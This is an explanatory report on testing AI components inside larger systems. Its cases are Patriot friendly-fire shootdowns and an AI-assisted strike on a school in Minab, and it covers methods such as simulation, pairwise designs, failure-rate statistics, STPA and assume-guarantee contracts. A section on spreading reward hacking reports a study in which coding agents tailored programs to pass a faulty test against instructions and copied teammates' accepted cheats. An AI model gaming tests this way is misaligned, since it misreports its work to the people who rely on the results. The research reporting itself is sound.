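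On 2 April, a battery reported an incoming missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. A second battery also reported a missile, which made the operators at both batteries and the command centre "increasingly confident", according to Central Command's findings quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). If interference misled both radars, the second report was not independent confirmation.

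In Hawley's account, the officer in charge at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare, but because they were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile searched for its target with its own seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot. The Washington Post's report says instead that the command centre ordered the launch. In either case, standby and automatic mode each worked as designed, and the danger came from combining them with an ambiguous order.

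The Defense Science Board identified three broad shortfalls. The identification equipment performed very poorly. Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the radar aircraft did not reliably share what they detected, so "a Patriot battery on the battlefield can be very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine ballistic missiles and some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also weakened the operators' ability to track everything else in the air.

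With so many flights, even a very low error rate was too high. The Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million observations, the two shootdowns would be an error rate of one in a million. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that would take about three million test trials without an error. But Patriot engaged 11 targets, and the same two errors are 18% of those. The reported error rate therefore depends heavily on whether testers count every observation or only engagements.

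Earlier tests and exercises had already revealed some of the problems. The Board says the identification equipment had performed poorly in many training exercises. Hawley says similar incidents had occurred in operational tests, but the Army did not act on them. A test could not easily have included a battery whose radios were still in transit, because nobody had planned that configuration.

Similar faults recurred in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the data link between the ships and aircraft kept dropping out, and that the crew did not clearly understand which identification functions were working.

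### The strike on a school in Minab

Patriot followed fixed rules, but in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the US military used newer AI to help select targets. On the first day, missiles hit a primary school in the city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had struck the school with two cruise missiles and killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had also found the United States at fault, and that officials said the cause was probably an intelligence error. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late October, so most of what follows comes from unnamed officials.

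The accounts agree most closely about the age of the intelligence. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, says that the military had identified the site as a military facility years earlier. By 2018, satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. The Decoder, summarising the Los Angeles Times, also gives the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures. The building's status is still disputed. The head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, told lawmakers that the school stood on an active missile base, according to Particle.news' *CENTCOM Says Iran School Sat on IRGC Missile Base*.

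Central Command planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources said that Maven's recommended targets included the school because military records still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. They also said that some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much and that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack. According to the Chinese summary, some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but a Palantir spokesperson said that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it. If both statements are accurate, some staff were relying on a check that Palantir did not consider its responsibility.

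Accounts conflict on what Anthropic's Claude did. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News (*Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*) that the military was using Claude extensively in Iran but that Claude did not draw up target lists. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude did not create targets directly but helped identify points of interest for intelligence officers. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike.

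Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that human error was more likely. The reports from September include over-reliance on AI among the causes. These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since relying on software to catch an outdated record is itself a human error. No published evidence shows that Claude caused the strike or rules out that it handled the record.

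If the officials' account of the intelligence is right, a test of the model alone would probably have found nothing wrong. A tester gives the model a set of records and checks whether its answers follow from them. If a record labels a site a "military facility", a model that treats it as one gives the expected answer. A tougher test could include an old label and a recent photograph that contradict each other, and check whether the model points this out. But it would not show whether Maven gave the model both items. The analyst's note was in another system, so even a perfect model might never have received it.

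Published scores for Maven measure a different thing, its accuracy at identifying objects. According to Pentagon figures from a 2024 report, cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's figure was below 30%. Those are poor scores, but nobody has reported that Maven misidentified an object in a picture of Minab.

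US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. If one target record in 1,000 were wrong in this way and nobody caught the errors, about 13 strikes would be mistaken, however accurately the model read the records. A tester could measure how many such errors get through by planting outdated records in a copy of the database, having the usual staff work through the usual number of targets in the usual time, and counting how many of the planted sites reach the final list.

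### What learned components add

Most of the failures in the Patriot and Minab cases could happen in a network without any AI, but learned components can cause others. *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of satellites that search large areas and decide among themselves how to do it. Lanus and colleagues argue that engineers can't list the requirements first and trace each one to a part, as they normally would, because nobody can list every condition the satellites will meet, and different groups of satellites can do the same job. They also propose that testing continue for as long as the satellites operate, because the software may keep learning after launch.

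Models that kept learning while in use were still unusual when the National Academies studied them in 2023. Developers typically trained a model, tested it, released it, and later retrained it. A tester can still count versions of such models, as in the example with eight systems. But a new version can cause trouble even if the format of its messages is unchanged. Suppose a command post raises an alarm whenever a drone's detector reports at least 80% confidence that it has found a person. If the army retrains the detector and it then reports lower confidence, the alarms may stop even though the detector has become more accurate.

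New versions are also arriving faster. Schmidt and Guertin, who have both served as the Pentagon's director of operational testing, warn in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (2026) that the military can field software faster than testers can assess it, and that a single faulty update can now affect many connected systems. Kane and Chaudhry report that Pentagon policy since January 2026 has required adoption of the most advanced models within 30 days of release, and that in May the number of suppliers cleared for its most secret networks rose from one to eight. If a network had a joint test every three months, several new models could join it between tests.

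### Cheating that spreads between agents

An AI agent can also behave differently because of what other agents do, even when its model stays the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to write a program and could run a set of tests on it, but one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. An honest agent could submit a correct program anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade tailoring the program to the tests, so an agent that did this to pass the faulty test was cheating.

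Agents in teams could open a file containing their teammates' programs, each marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if it had not.

| Situation of the GPT-5.6 Luna agent | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, with the file still empty | 33% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the file | 4% |
| In a team, with an accepted cheat in the file | 94% |

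The contrast between 7% and 94% slightly overstates the influence of teammates. The team instructions also said that programs that passed the tests would be accepted, and this sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat. In an experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the file, adding the first one raised cheating from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1.

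An AI reviewer that checked the programs rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the file also cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked much better before the system had accepted anything. With the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the file had no label, and 82% cheated when it was marked as accepted.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each. Nothing was marked as accepted. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

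The effect depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. For that model, testing a single agent would have given the right impression. But Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so one model's good result may not carry over to other versions or tasks. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often cheating would start and spread in ordinary work.

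An ordinary test of one agent could show that GPT-5.6 Luna copies accepted cheats, because in many of the experiments the "teammates" were only entries in a prepared file that a tester could add. But to think of adding it, the tester would have to know beforehand that agents in the finished system will read one another's marked work. Finding out how far a cheat spreads, or whether a warning arrives in time to stop it, still requires a network of agents.

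## How can an AI component be tested inside the whole system?

Even a test team with full access to a system can't test every situation the system might face. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that weather, terrain, bystanders, opponents and teammates could combine in billions or trillions of ways for an autonomous machine. The most realistic test methods are too slow and expensive to cover more than a few of these combinations, so covering many requires simplified tests. Teams therefore use several methods, usually starting with the cheapest and least realistic.

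### From simulation to ordinary use

Take the drone that searches hillsides for lost walkers, and suppose its maker wants to fit a new detector.

The team starts with a simulation in which the drone, the hillside and the walkers are computer models, but the detector is the actual code that will fly. If a search takes half an hour, 1,000 computers that each run ten times faster than real time can simulate 480,000 searches a day, including some that would be too dangerous to fly. The team can find crude faults this way, such as a drone that circles endlessly between two walkers. A simulation misses whatever nobody has modelled, such as dew on the lens. It also costs a lot to build, and the maker may not hand over its software unless the purchase contract requires it. The Department of Defense suggests that simulation can cover trillions of scenarios. At 480,000 a day, a trillion searches would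 take more than 5,000 years, so such numbers are realistic only for very short, simple scenarios.

Next, the team keeps the simulated hillside but runs the software on the drone's own computer, perhaps with the real camera or motors connected. This exposes delays and can also reveal differences between processors, such as the tiny rounding errors that turned simulated dogfights from wins into losses. Real hardware runs in real time, so one test rig can run at most 48 half-hour searches a day, and the scenery is still artificial.

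An exercise can then mix three kinds of participant. *Live* participants are real people and machines in a real place, *virtual* participants are real people operating simulated equipment, and *constructive* participants are simulated people with simulated equipment. For example, a real drone might share a hillside with nine computer-generated drones while an operator in a simulator directs another. The X-62A's first AI flights, against simulated opponents, were a small-scale version. Such exercises can show how a machine performs in a crowd, or how its operators cope with the machine, without the risk of a collision. But a real camera can't see a simulated walker, so somebody has to insert the walker into the pictures or the detector's output, which bypasses part of the system under test. Connecting the simulators is also difficult, since even two common game engines represent rotation differently.

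A field trial uses the real drone in real conditions, but the team still decides what the drone will encounter, with volunteers playing the walkers on a closed site. Wind, vibration and dew now affect the result, but the team can test only in the weather it gets. To limit the cost of a crash, engineers can try the software on cheaper aircraft first. The Department of Defense describes moving from simulated aircraft to cheap small drones, then to a complex stand-in such as the X-62A, and finally to the aircraft that will go into service. However, a small aircraft may not have room for the full computer, and faults that depend on the complete machine may not appear on it.

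In an operational test, a rescue team uses the drone in its usual work. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), on testing in the US Air Force, explains that developmental tests check contract specifications and, at the basic level, flight safety, while operational tests focus on tactics and operating concepts. A drone could therefore meet every contract specification and still fail the operational test, for example because checking its false alarms takes longer than searching on foot. Operational tests need trained crews and cover the fewest conditions.

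Monitoring after release can find faults that are too rare for a trial to find reliably. If a fault appears in one search in 10,000, a trial of 500 searches has about a 5% chance of revealing it, but a fleet that flies 200 searches a day will meet it about once every 50 days. The Department of Defense gives the rarity of many serious failures as a reason to keep testing a system after accepting it. However, users are exposed to the fault before anyone finds it. Monitoring can also miss failures that leave no trace. If a drone flies over a walker and reports nothing, the operators may never learn of the mistake. The Department of Defense therefore recommends adding staged scenarios and *red teams*, people who deliberately try to make the system fail. These take staff time and can interrupt normal work.

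### Comparing recordings, simulators and test sites

LNE, the French metrology laboratory, has ranked three of the places where a team can test. In the version Avrin published, 1 is the best rank.

| | Recorded datasets | Simulators | Physical test sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of scenarios | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Realism of scenarios | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Producing new data | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Closed-loop testing | 3 | 2 | 1 |
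| Repeatability | Joint 1 | Joint 1 | 3 |
| Cost of each test | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Keeping data up to date | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Recordings rank above simulators for realism because they come from the real world, but they allow only open-loop tests.

Ranks don't show how large the differences are, and some ranks depend on the application. For self-driving software, scoring on recordings is orders of magnitude faster than running a full simulation, which seems to contradict the ranking for cost. The ranking makes more sense if cost includes the work of collecting and labelling the recordings.

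### Adding one part at a time

In May 2024, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2024) published testing frameworks that cover four areas. A team testing the search drone might ask the following questions in each area.

| Area of testing | Question about the search drone |
|---|---|
| Model | Does the detector find people in pictures it has not seen before? |
| Systems integration | Does it still find them with this camera, tracker and autopilot? |
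| Human systems integration | Can operators understand its alerts and correct its mistakes? |
| Operational | Does the rescue team find people sooner? |

A separate area for systems integration makes it harder to go straight from a good model score to a finished aircraft. The Department of Defense likewise advises its testers to start with a component and its data source, such as a detector and its camera. They then test all the components that together work out where things are, then the complete machine, and finally several machines working together.

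Connecting parts in stages narrows the search for the cause of a problem. Ten parts form 45 pairs, so if a team connects all ten at once and a problem appears, any of those pairs could be responsible, as could a single part or a larger group. If nine parts already work together and the team adds the tenth, there are only nine new pairs to check. The team can also remove the new part and see whether the problem goes away. This is the best way to trace emergent behaviour. If Uber's engineers had first run their tracker with steady labels, and tracks had begun to disappear only after they connected the real detector, they would have known to check the detector's output.

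A new part can expose an old fault in a group of parts that seemed to work, and some behaviour appears only when the complete system operates in the real world. For this reason, the Department of Defense calls integration testing necessary but not sufficient for finding emergent behaviour.

A team can also look for bad interactions before connecting anything. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, or STPA, is a method based on the view of safety that Leveson advocates. It has four steps:

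1. List the losses to prevent, such as a drone hitting a walker, and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what feedback each controller gets.
3. For each command, ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it at all, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to continue it for too long or too short a time.
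4. Work out what could cause each of these dangerous commands.

The Department of Defense describes a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas on an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through its mandatory airworthiness and safety processes when a team of experts applied STPA. They found another 50 safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight test procedures. Some handovers between the human and the software were ambiguous, and a manoeuvre meant to make the switch to human control safe could be dangerous. A better score for the neural network would not have removed these faults, which lay in how the parts fit together. One case can't show how much STPA usually finds, and the results depend heavily on the analysts' skill. STPA also doesn't estimate how likely each problem is, so the team still has to run tests.

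### Covering every pair of settings

Eight systems with three versions each can form 6,561 configurations, too many to test. But if failures usually come from two versions that don't work together, a tester only needs to test each pair of versions from different systems together at least once, which engineers call a *pairwise design*.

Each of the 28 pairs of systems has nine combinations of versions, for a total of 252. One test of the whole network covers 28 of these, one for each pair, so at least nine tests are needed. The following 15 tests cover all 252.

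| Test | Versions of systems 1, 2, 3, 4 | Versions of systems 5, 6, 7, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 3, 2 | 1, 3, 3, 2 |
| 4 | 2, 1, 2, 2 | 2, 1, 2, 2 |
| 5 | 2, 2, 3, 1 | 2, 2, 3, 1 |
| 6 | 2, 3, 1, 3 | 2, 3, 1, 3 |
| 7 | 3, 1, 3, 3 | 3, 1, 3, 3 |
| 8 | 3, 2, 1, 2 | 3, 2, 1, 2 |
| 9 | 3, 3, 2, 1 | 3, 3, 2, 1 |
| 10 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
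| 11 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| 12 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 13 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| 14 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 15 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |

The first nine tests fully cover every pair of systems except 1 and 5, 2 and 6, 3 and 7, and 4 and 8. In those tests, both systems in each of these four pairs always have the same version, so the last six tests give them different versions. At one test a day, the team finishes in 15 days instead of 18 years. More efficient designs need slightly fewer tests. The same method works for other factors, such as weather or the state of the radio network.

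A pairwise design can miss a fault that requires three settings at once. In Hawley's account, the second Patriot shootdown involved automatic mode, launchers on standby and an ambiguous order, so testing every pair of these might not have revealed the danger. The eight systems have 1,512 combinations of three versions. Fifteen tests can cover at most 840 of them, and covering them all takes at least 27. No design helps with a factor that nobody has listed, such as a battery whose radios are still in transit. Because some combinations occur in only one test, the tests could also easily miss a fault that appears in one run out of ten.

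### Combining cheap tests with realistic ones

A team can also use cheap simulated tests to decide which expensive, realistic tests to run. The Department of Defense recommends running a large batch of simple tests in simulation and dropping the conditions in which the AI is already known to fail or to succeed easily. The team then runs realistic tests in the remaining conditions. If the results disagree with the simulation, the team looks for the flaw in the simulation, corrects it and runs the batch again.

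Information theory supports this. A flight that is equally likely to succeed or fail yields one bit of information, whereas a flight with a 99% chance of success yields only 0.08 bits on average. But the team uses the simulator to predict which flights are easy. If the simulator wrongly shows that the drone always finds walkers in snow, nobody will fly in snow and discover the error. It therefore makes sense to choose some real flights at random.

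*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) illustrates combining tests with a system that finds people and vehicles in drone video. One component detects the targets, a second tracks them, and a third places them on a map. *Fidelity* means how accurately a test represents the system and its surroundings. For the lower-fidelity versions, the researchers blurred the video of people and used a drone with a poorer camera for vehicles. They also compared performance on video game footage with performance on real combat footage.

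Seif and colleagues plotted the detector's errors and found that most were near the edges of the picture. A single accuracy score would have hidden this pattern, which suggests testing a target that stays at the edge of the camera's view in the next realistic trial. They also call for ways to merge results from tests of different fidelity into one estimate, but they don't calculate one for their drone.

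A standard statistical technique called *control variates* shows how this could work. Suppose the search drone finds 70% of walkers in 20 real searches. In simulated copies of the same 20 searches it finds 85%, and over 10,000 simulated searches it finds 80%. The 20 searches were apparently easier than average, so the real figure should come down:

estimate = real result + b × (simulated result for all searches − simulated result for the same 20)

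If real and simulated results vary by the same amount from search to search, the best value for b is the correlation between them, ρ. If ρ is 0.8, the estimate is 70 + 0.8 × (80 − 85), or 66%.

The estimate is also more precise, because its variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ². The 20 flights therefore give the same precision as 20 ÷ 0.36, or about 56, flights without a simulator. With ρ at 0.3, the equivalent is only about 22. The simulator can be much too optimistic on average and still help, as long as the searches that are hard in simulation are also hard in reality. The team has to check this with real flights, and 20 flights give only a rough estimate of ρ. The 20 flights also have to be typical of real searches. If the team picked them because they were difficult or uncertain, the result would not be the drone's success rate in use.

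### Swapping one component

To find out whether a new detector improves the drone, the team can change the detector and keep everything else the same, including the searches. Open designs with standard connections make this easier, and the X-62A's engineers could swap AI agents within minutes.

Using the same searches for both detectors also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the drone flies the same 200 searches with each detector, and detector A succeeds in 180 and B in 168. Both succeed in 162 searches and both fail in 14, so those searches don't help show which is better. In the other 24, A alone succeeds 18 times and B alone 6 times. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 44 experiments. If the team had instead flown each detector on 200 different searches with the same success rates, a gap at least that large would occur by chance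 about once in 14 experiments. The shared searches therefore give fairly good evidence that A is better in this drone, while separate searches would give only weak evidence.

A new component can look worse than it is when swapped in, because engineers may have tuned the rest of the system to suit the old one. Wu and colleagues found that their pedestrian detector did worse with some better distance estimates until they changed its training. The team should therefore test the new component first as a direct replacement, to see what the owner gets from a simple upgrade, and again after adjusting the parts around it, to see what the component can achieve.

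Changing one component at a time can also miss an interaction. Suppose the drone succeeds in 80% of searches. A new detector raises this to 84%, and a new tracker, with the old detector, raises it to 83%. Adding the two improvements gives an expected success rate of 87% with both. But if the new tracker depends on a quirk of the old detector, the actual rate might be 78%. The team has to test all four combinations to find out. GLM-5.3 and Codex were a real pair that was unusually dangerous together.

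### How many missions without a failure are enough?

After testing the combinations, the team may want to put a limit on how often the complete system fails. Suppose the system fails on a share p of missions, independently. The chance that it completes n missions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

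The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 missions without a failure, the team can say with 95% confidence that the system fails on no more than about 1% of missions. To show that it fails on fewer than one in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 missions without a failure, which takes more than eight years at ten missions a day. A test that allows one failure needs about 47,000 missions, and a test that allows two needs about 63,000.

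A safe system can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is one in 30,000 missions, a third of the allowed rate, it has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 missions without a failure.

The missions must also be independent and resemble real ones. The simulator described earlier could run 30,000 searches in an hour and a half, but the result would be an upper limit on how often the system fails over a simulated hillside. Flying one route 30,000 times on calm afternoons would reveal little about how the system performs in storms.

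Approving a system for a narrower use leaves fewer conditions to test. The Department of Defense suggests certifying autonomous systems for one task at a time, as instructors do with human trainees. The drone might first get permission to search only open ground in daylight.

Adding a safeguard can also reduce the number of trials needed. The Department of Defense says weaker evidence is enough for certification if the machine has a validated runtime safeguard that steps in before a dangerous action. If the machine attempts a dangerous action on fewer than one mission in 100, and the safeguard misses fewer than one in 100 of those actions, accidents happen on fewer than one mission in 10,000. The team can show the first rate with 300 missions free of dangerous actions, and the second with 300 dangerous actions that the safeguard stops. This takes 600 trials instead of 30,000, although combining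 two 95% bounds guarantees only 90% confidence in the result. However, the team has to produce the 300 dangerous actions deliberately. If they differ from the ones the machine would really attempt, the estimate of how often the safeguard fails could be badly wrong.

### What happens to the evidence after an update?

Strictly speaking, 30,000 missions without a failure are evidence only about the version that flew them. If the maker updates the drone every 12 weeks and the fleet flies 100 missions a week, each version completes at most 1,200 missions. Even if none of them fails, the team can conclude only that the version's failure rate is below about one in 400 missions, however many years the drone is in service.

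Some of the old evidence can carry over if the team compares the versions. When the new version fails on a mission, either the old version would have failed too or the two versions behaved differently. Therefore

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of missions on which the versions behave differently

Suppose the old version flew 30,000 missions without a failure. The team then runs both versions through 30,000 more in an accurate simulator and sees no difference in behaviour. The old version's failure rate and the rate at which the two versions behave differently are each below one in 10,000, so the new version fails on fewer than two missions in 10,000, with at least 90% confidence.

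This works well for a small software repair. It is harder to apply to a retrained detector, whose output changes slightly on nearly every image. The team can ignore differences that don't affect what the drone does, but retraining is usually meant to change what the drone does on some missions. If the versions behave differently on 1% of missions, the formula can't guarantee a failure rate below 1%. The comparison is still useful because it shows which missions the team should examine first.

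A machine that learns while in use is effectively updated continuously. The Department of Defense describes test results for such systems as only a snapshot. It gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces. This might help the vehicle in a wood but seriously limit it on bare earth, and a test from the week before would not have shown either effect.

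Test evidence can also go out of date when people use the same machine differently. Engineers designed the American GBU-12 laser-guided bomb for fixed targets such as buildings, and crews later worked out how to use it against moving vehicles. An autonomous weapon would have to make that kind of adaptation by itself, and its earlier tests might not include anything similar.

Developers can plot failures over successive versions to predict when a system will be good enough. The Department of Defense recommends these curves, but warns that most of the models behind them don't account for changes in the environment. A curve based on summer searches could mislead developers about how the drone will perform in its first winter.

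### The Pentagon's evaluation harness

In March 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for an *evaluation harness*. This is software that runs tests and scores the results, not the harness that connects a language model to its tools. According to DefenseScoop (2026), the solicitation calls for "rigorous, reproducible, vendor-agnostic assessment of any AI system" against criteria set by the government. Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026) reports that the government wants to assess new models on mission-specific benchmarks as soon as developers release them.

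An automated testing system would suit a military that has to adopt new models within 30 days of their release. It could repeat the same tests quickly and at little cost after each update, so the military would have some evidence about the new version from the start.

ExecutiveGov reports that the benchmarks for the project, called Mystic Depot, must have clear scoring rules, distinguish between levels of performance, and use open models to set a fair baseline. The system should also measure whether people and machines together get better results than either alone. This is worth measuring because doctors with a language model did worse than the model alone in all three medical trials.

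Building a harness for "any AI system" will be difficult. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (2024), a study for the Department of Defense, concluded that harnesses for AI-enabled systems and generative AI needed more research. A harness for a complete system must account for its users and the other systems it works with, some of which may change over time. Generative AI adds other problems, such as how to weigh results on tasks whose goals conflict.

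Tests with people will probably be the hardest to keep up to date. Software can test a new model on 10,000 questions overnight, but a comparison with human analysts has to wait for the analysts to finish. If they need six weeks, the supplier may have replaced the model by then.

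## Can a component be tested alone against requirements drawn from the system?

Testing the complete system in every condition and after every update takes more missions than most teams can run. The Department of Defense accepts that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components and recommends mathematical methods alongside physical tests. The main alternative is to analyse the system to work out what it needs from the component, then test the component alone against that requirement. For example, a tester needs only the detector and some video to check the earlier requirement that it never miss five frames in a row.

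### From stopping distance to frames

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres a second (54 km/h) when a pedestrian comes into view 40 metres ahead. If the car brakes at 6 m/s², it needs 15² ÷ (2 × 6), or 18.75 metres, to stop. That leaves 21.25 metres, which the car covers in 1.42 seconds. If planning and actuation (getting the brakes to respond) take 0.4 seconds, the detector has about one second to report the pedestrian. In general,

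time for the detector = (d − v² ÷ 2a) ÷ v − t

where d is the distance to the pedestrian, v the speed, a the braking rate and t the delay in the rest of the car.

| Road | Braking rate | Braking distance | Time before braking must start | Time for the detector | Frames, at ten a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 6 m/s² | 18.75 m | 1.42 s | 1.02 s | 10 |
| Wet | 3.5 m/s² | 32.1 m | 0.52 s | 0.12 s | 1 |

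A detector that always finds the pedestrian by the fifth frame passes on the dry road but fails on the wet one, even if rain doesn't affect its pictures. If a detector misses 5% of frames, independently, the chance that it misses ten in a row is about 1 in 10 trillion.

The manufacturer can also change the requirement by making the car slow down in rain. At 12.5 metres a second (45 km/h) on the wet road, the detector again has about a second, so the car can use the same detector.

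### Working back from a loss

This calculation quantifies a danger that somebody has already identified. To find dangers, analysts can use STPA, the hazard analysis that turned up another 50 safety issues in an uncrewed aircraft. They work back from a loss to the unsafe commands that could lead to it, and then to what could cause those commands. The standard guide is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018).

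Thomas (2024), who teaches the method at MIT, gives the example of a spacecraft landing on its legs. The loss is a crash, and the unsafe command is the computer switching off the thrusters while the craft is still in the air. The computer does this because it has wrongly registered a landing, after the legs vibrated as they unfolded and set off a touchdown signal.

The sensor and the computer could each pass their own tests. The analysis leads to a requirement that an ordinary sensor test might not check, such as that the sensor must not signal touchdown while the legs are unfolding.

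For the car, the loss is hitting a pedestrian. A *hazard*, as VTT, a Finnish research centre, defines it, is a state that comes before a loss and that designers can eliminate or control. Here the hazard is being closer to the pedestrian than the car's stopping distance. One unsafe command is braking too late, which could have several causes:

| Why the car brakes too late | Resulting requirement |
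|---|---|
| The detector takes too long to find the pedestrian | Report within ten frames on a dry road, or one on a wet road |
| The pedestrian's label changes and the tracker discards the old positions, as in Tempe | Keep the positions when the label changes |
| The camera fails and the detector returns an empty list | Report "no picture" differently from "no obstacle" |
| The planner assumes a dry road | Measure the road's grip, or assume that it is wet |

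A tester can check the first three on a detector or tracker alone. Only the first resembles anything on a detection leaderboard.

### Contracts between the parts

Engineers can write such requirements as *assume-guarantee contracts*. A contract states the assumptions about a component's inputs and surroundings, and the guarantees the component must meet when those assumptions hold. For the components to work together, each one's guarantees must satisfy its neighbours' assumptions.

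| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Power and a clean lens | A picture every 0.1 seconds |
| Detector | A picture every 0.1 seconds, with the pedestrian in view from 40 metres | A report within ten frames |
| Planner and brakes | A report within one second, a speed of at most 15 m/s, and a road that allows braking at 6 m/s² | The car stops in time |

Three suppliers could each test one row. A supplier that changes its product only has to show that the new version meets the same contract. On a wet road, the camera and detector may both meet their contracts, but the car can still hit the pedestrian because the planner's assumption about the road is false.

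Software can also derive a missing contract. *Pacti* (2023) describes a tool that works out what a detector has to do, given the contracts for the whole vehicle and its controller. In its example of a car approaching a crosswalk, the aim is to find the lowest detection rates that still give the car the required probability of behaving safely.

However, a high score for satisfying a contract can be misleading. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for checking systems with learned components, uses the standard logical definition, under which a run satisfies the contract if the guarantee G holds or the assumption A fails. Suppose a detector's contract assumes daylight, half of all drives are at night, and the detector breaks its guarantee on 2% of daytime drives. It satisfies the contract on 99% of all drives, even if it never detects anyone at night. A buyer therefore also needs to know how often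 the assumption holds.

### Errors that the system can tolerate

A requirement drawn from the system can be looser than "give the right answer". Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues derived one in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) for TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. The network estimates from a picture how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing. A simple controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right.

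The researchers analysed the controller and the aircraft's movement without the network, allowing the estimates to be arbitrarily wrong. They worked out which sequences of estimates could take the aircraft more than 8 metres from the centreline or turn it more than 35 degrees. Ruling out only those sequences gives the *weakest assumption*, which is the least that any network must satisfy to keep this aircraft safe.

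In the simplest version there are three positions and three headings, so the network has nine possible answers. If the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, three answers are safe: the correct one, "centre, pointing right" and "on the right, pointing straight". All three make the controller turn left. If the aircraft is on the right but pointing straight, six of the nine are safe. An accuracy score would count the safe but incorrect answers as errors.

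A tester can check these rules on single labelled pictures, without an aircraft. The project's industrial partner uses the rules to help write requirements for the network. Passing such tests doesn't prove that the network will always satisfy them. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a proof infeasible because the network is too complex and nobody can precisely model everything the camera might see.

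### A proof for a simulated runway

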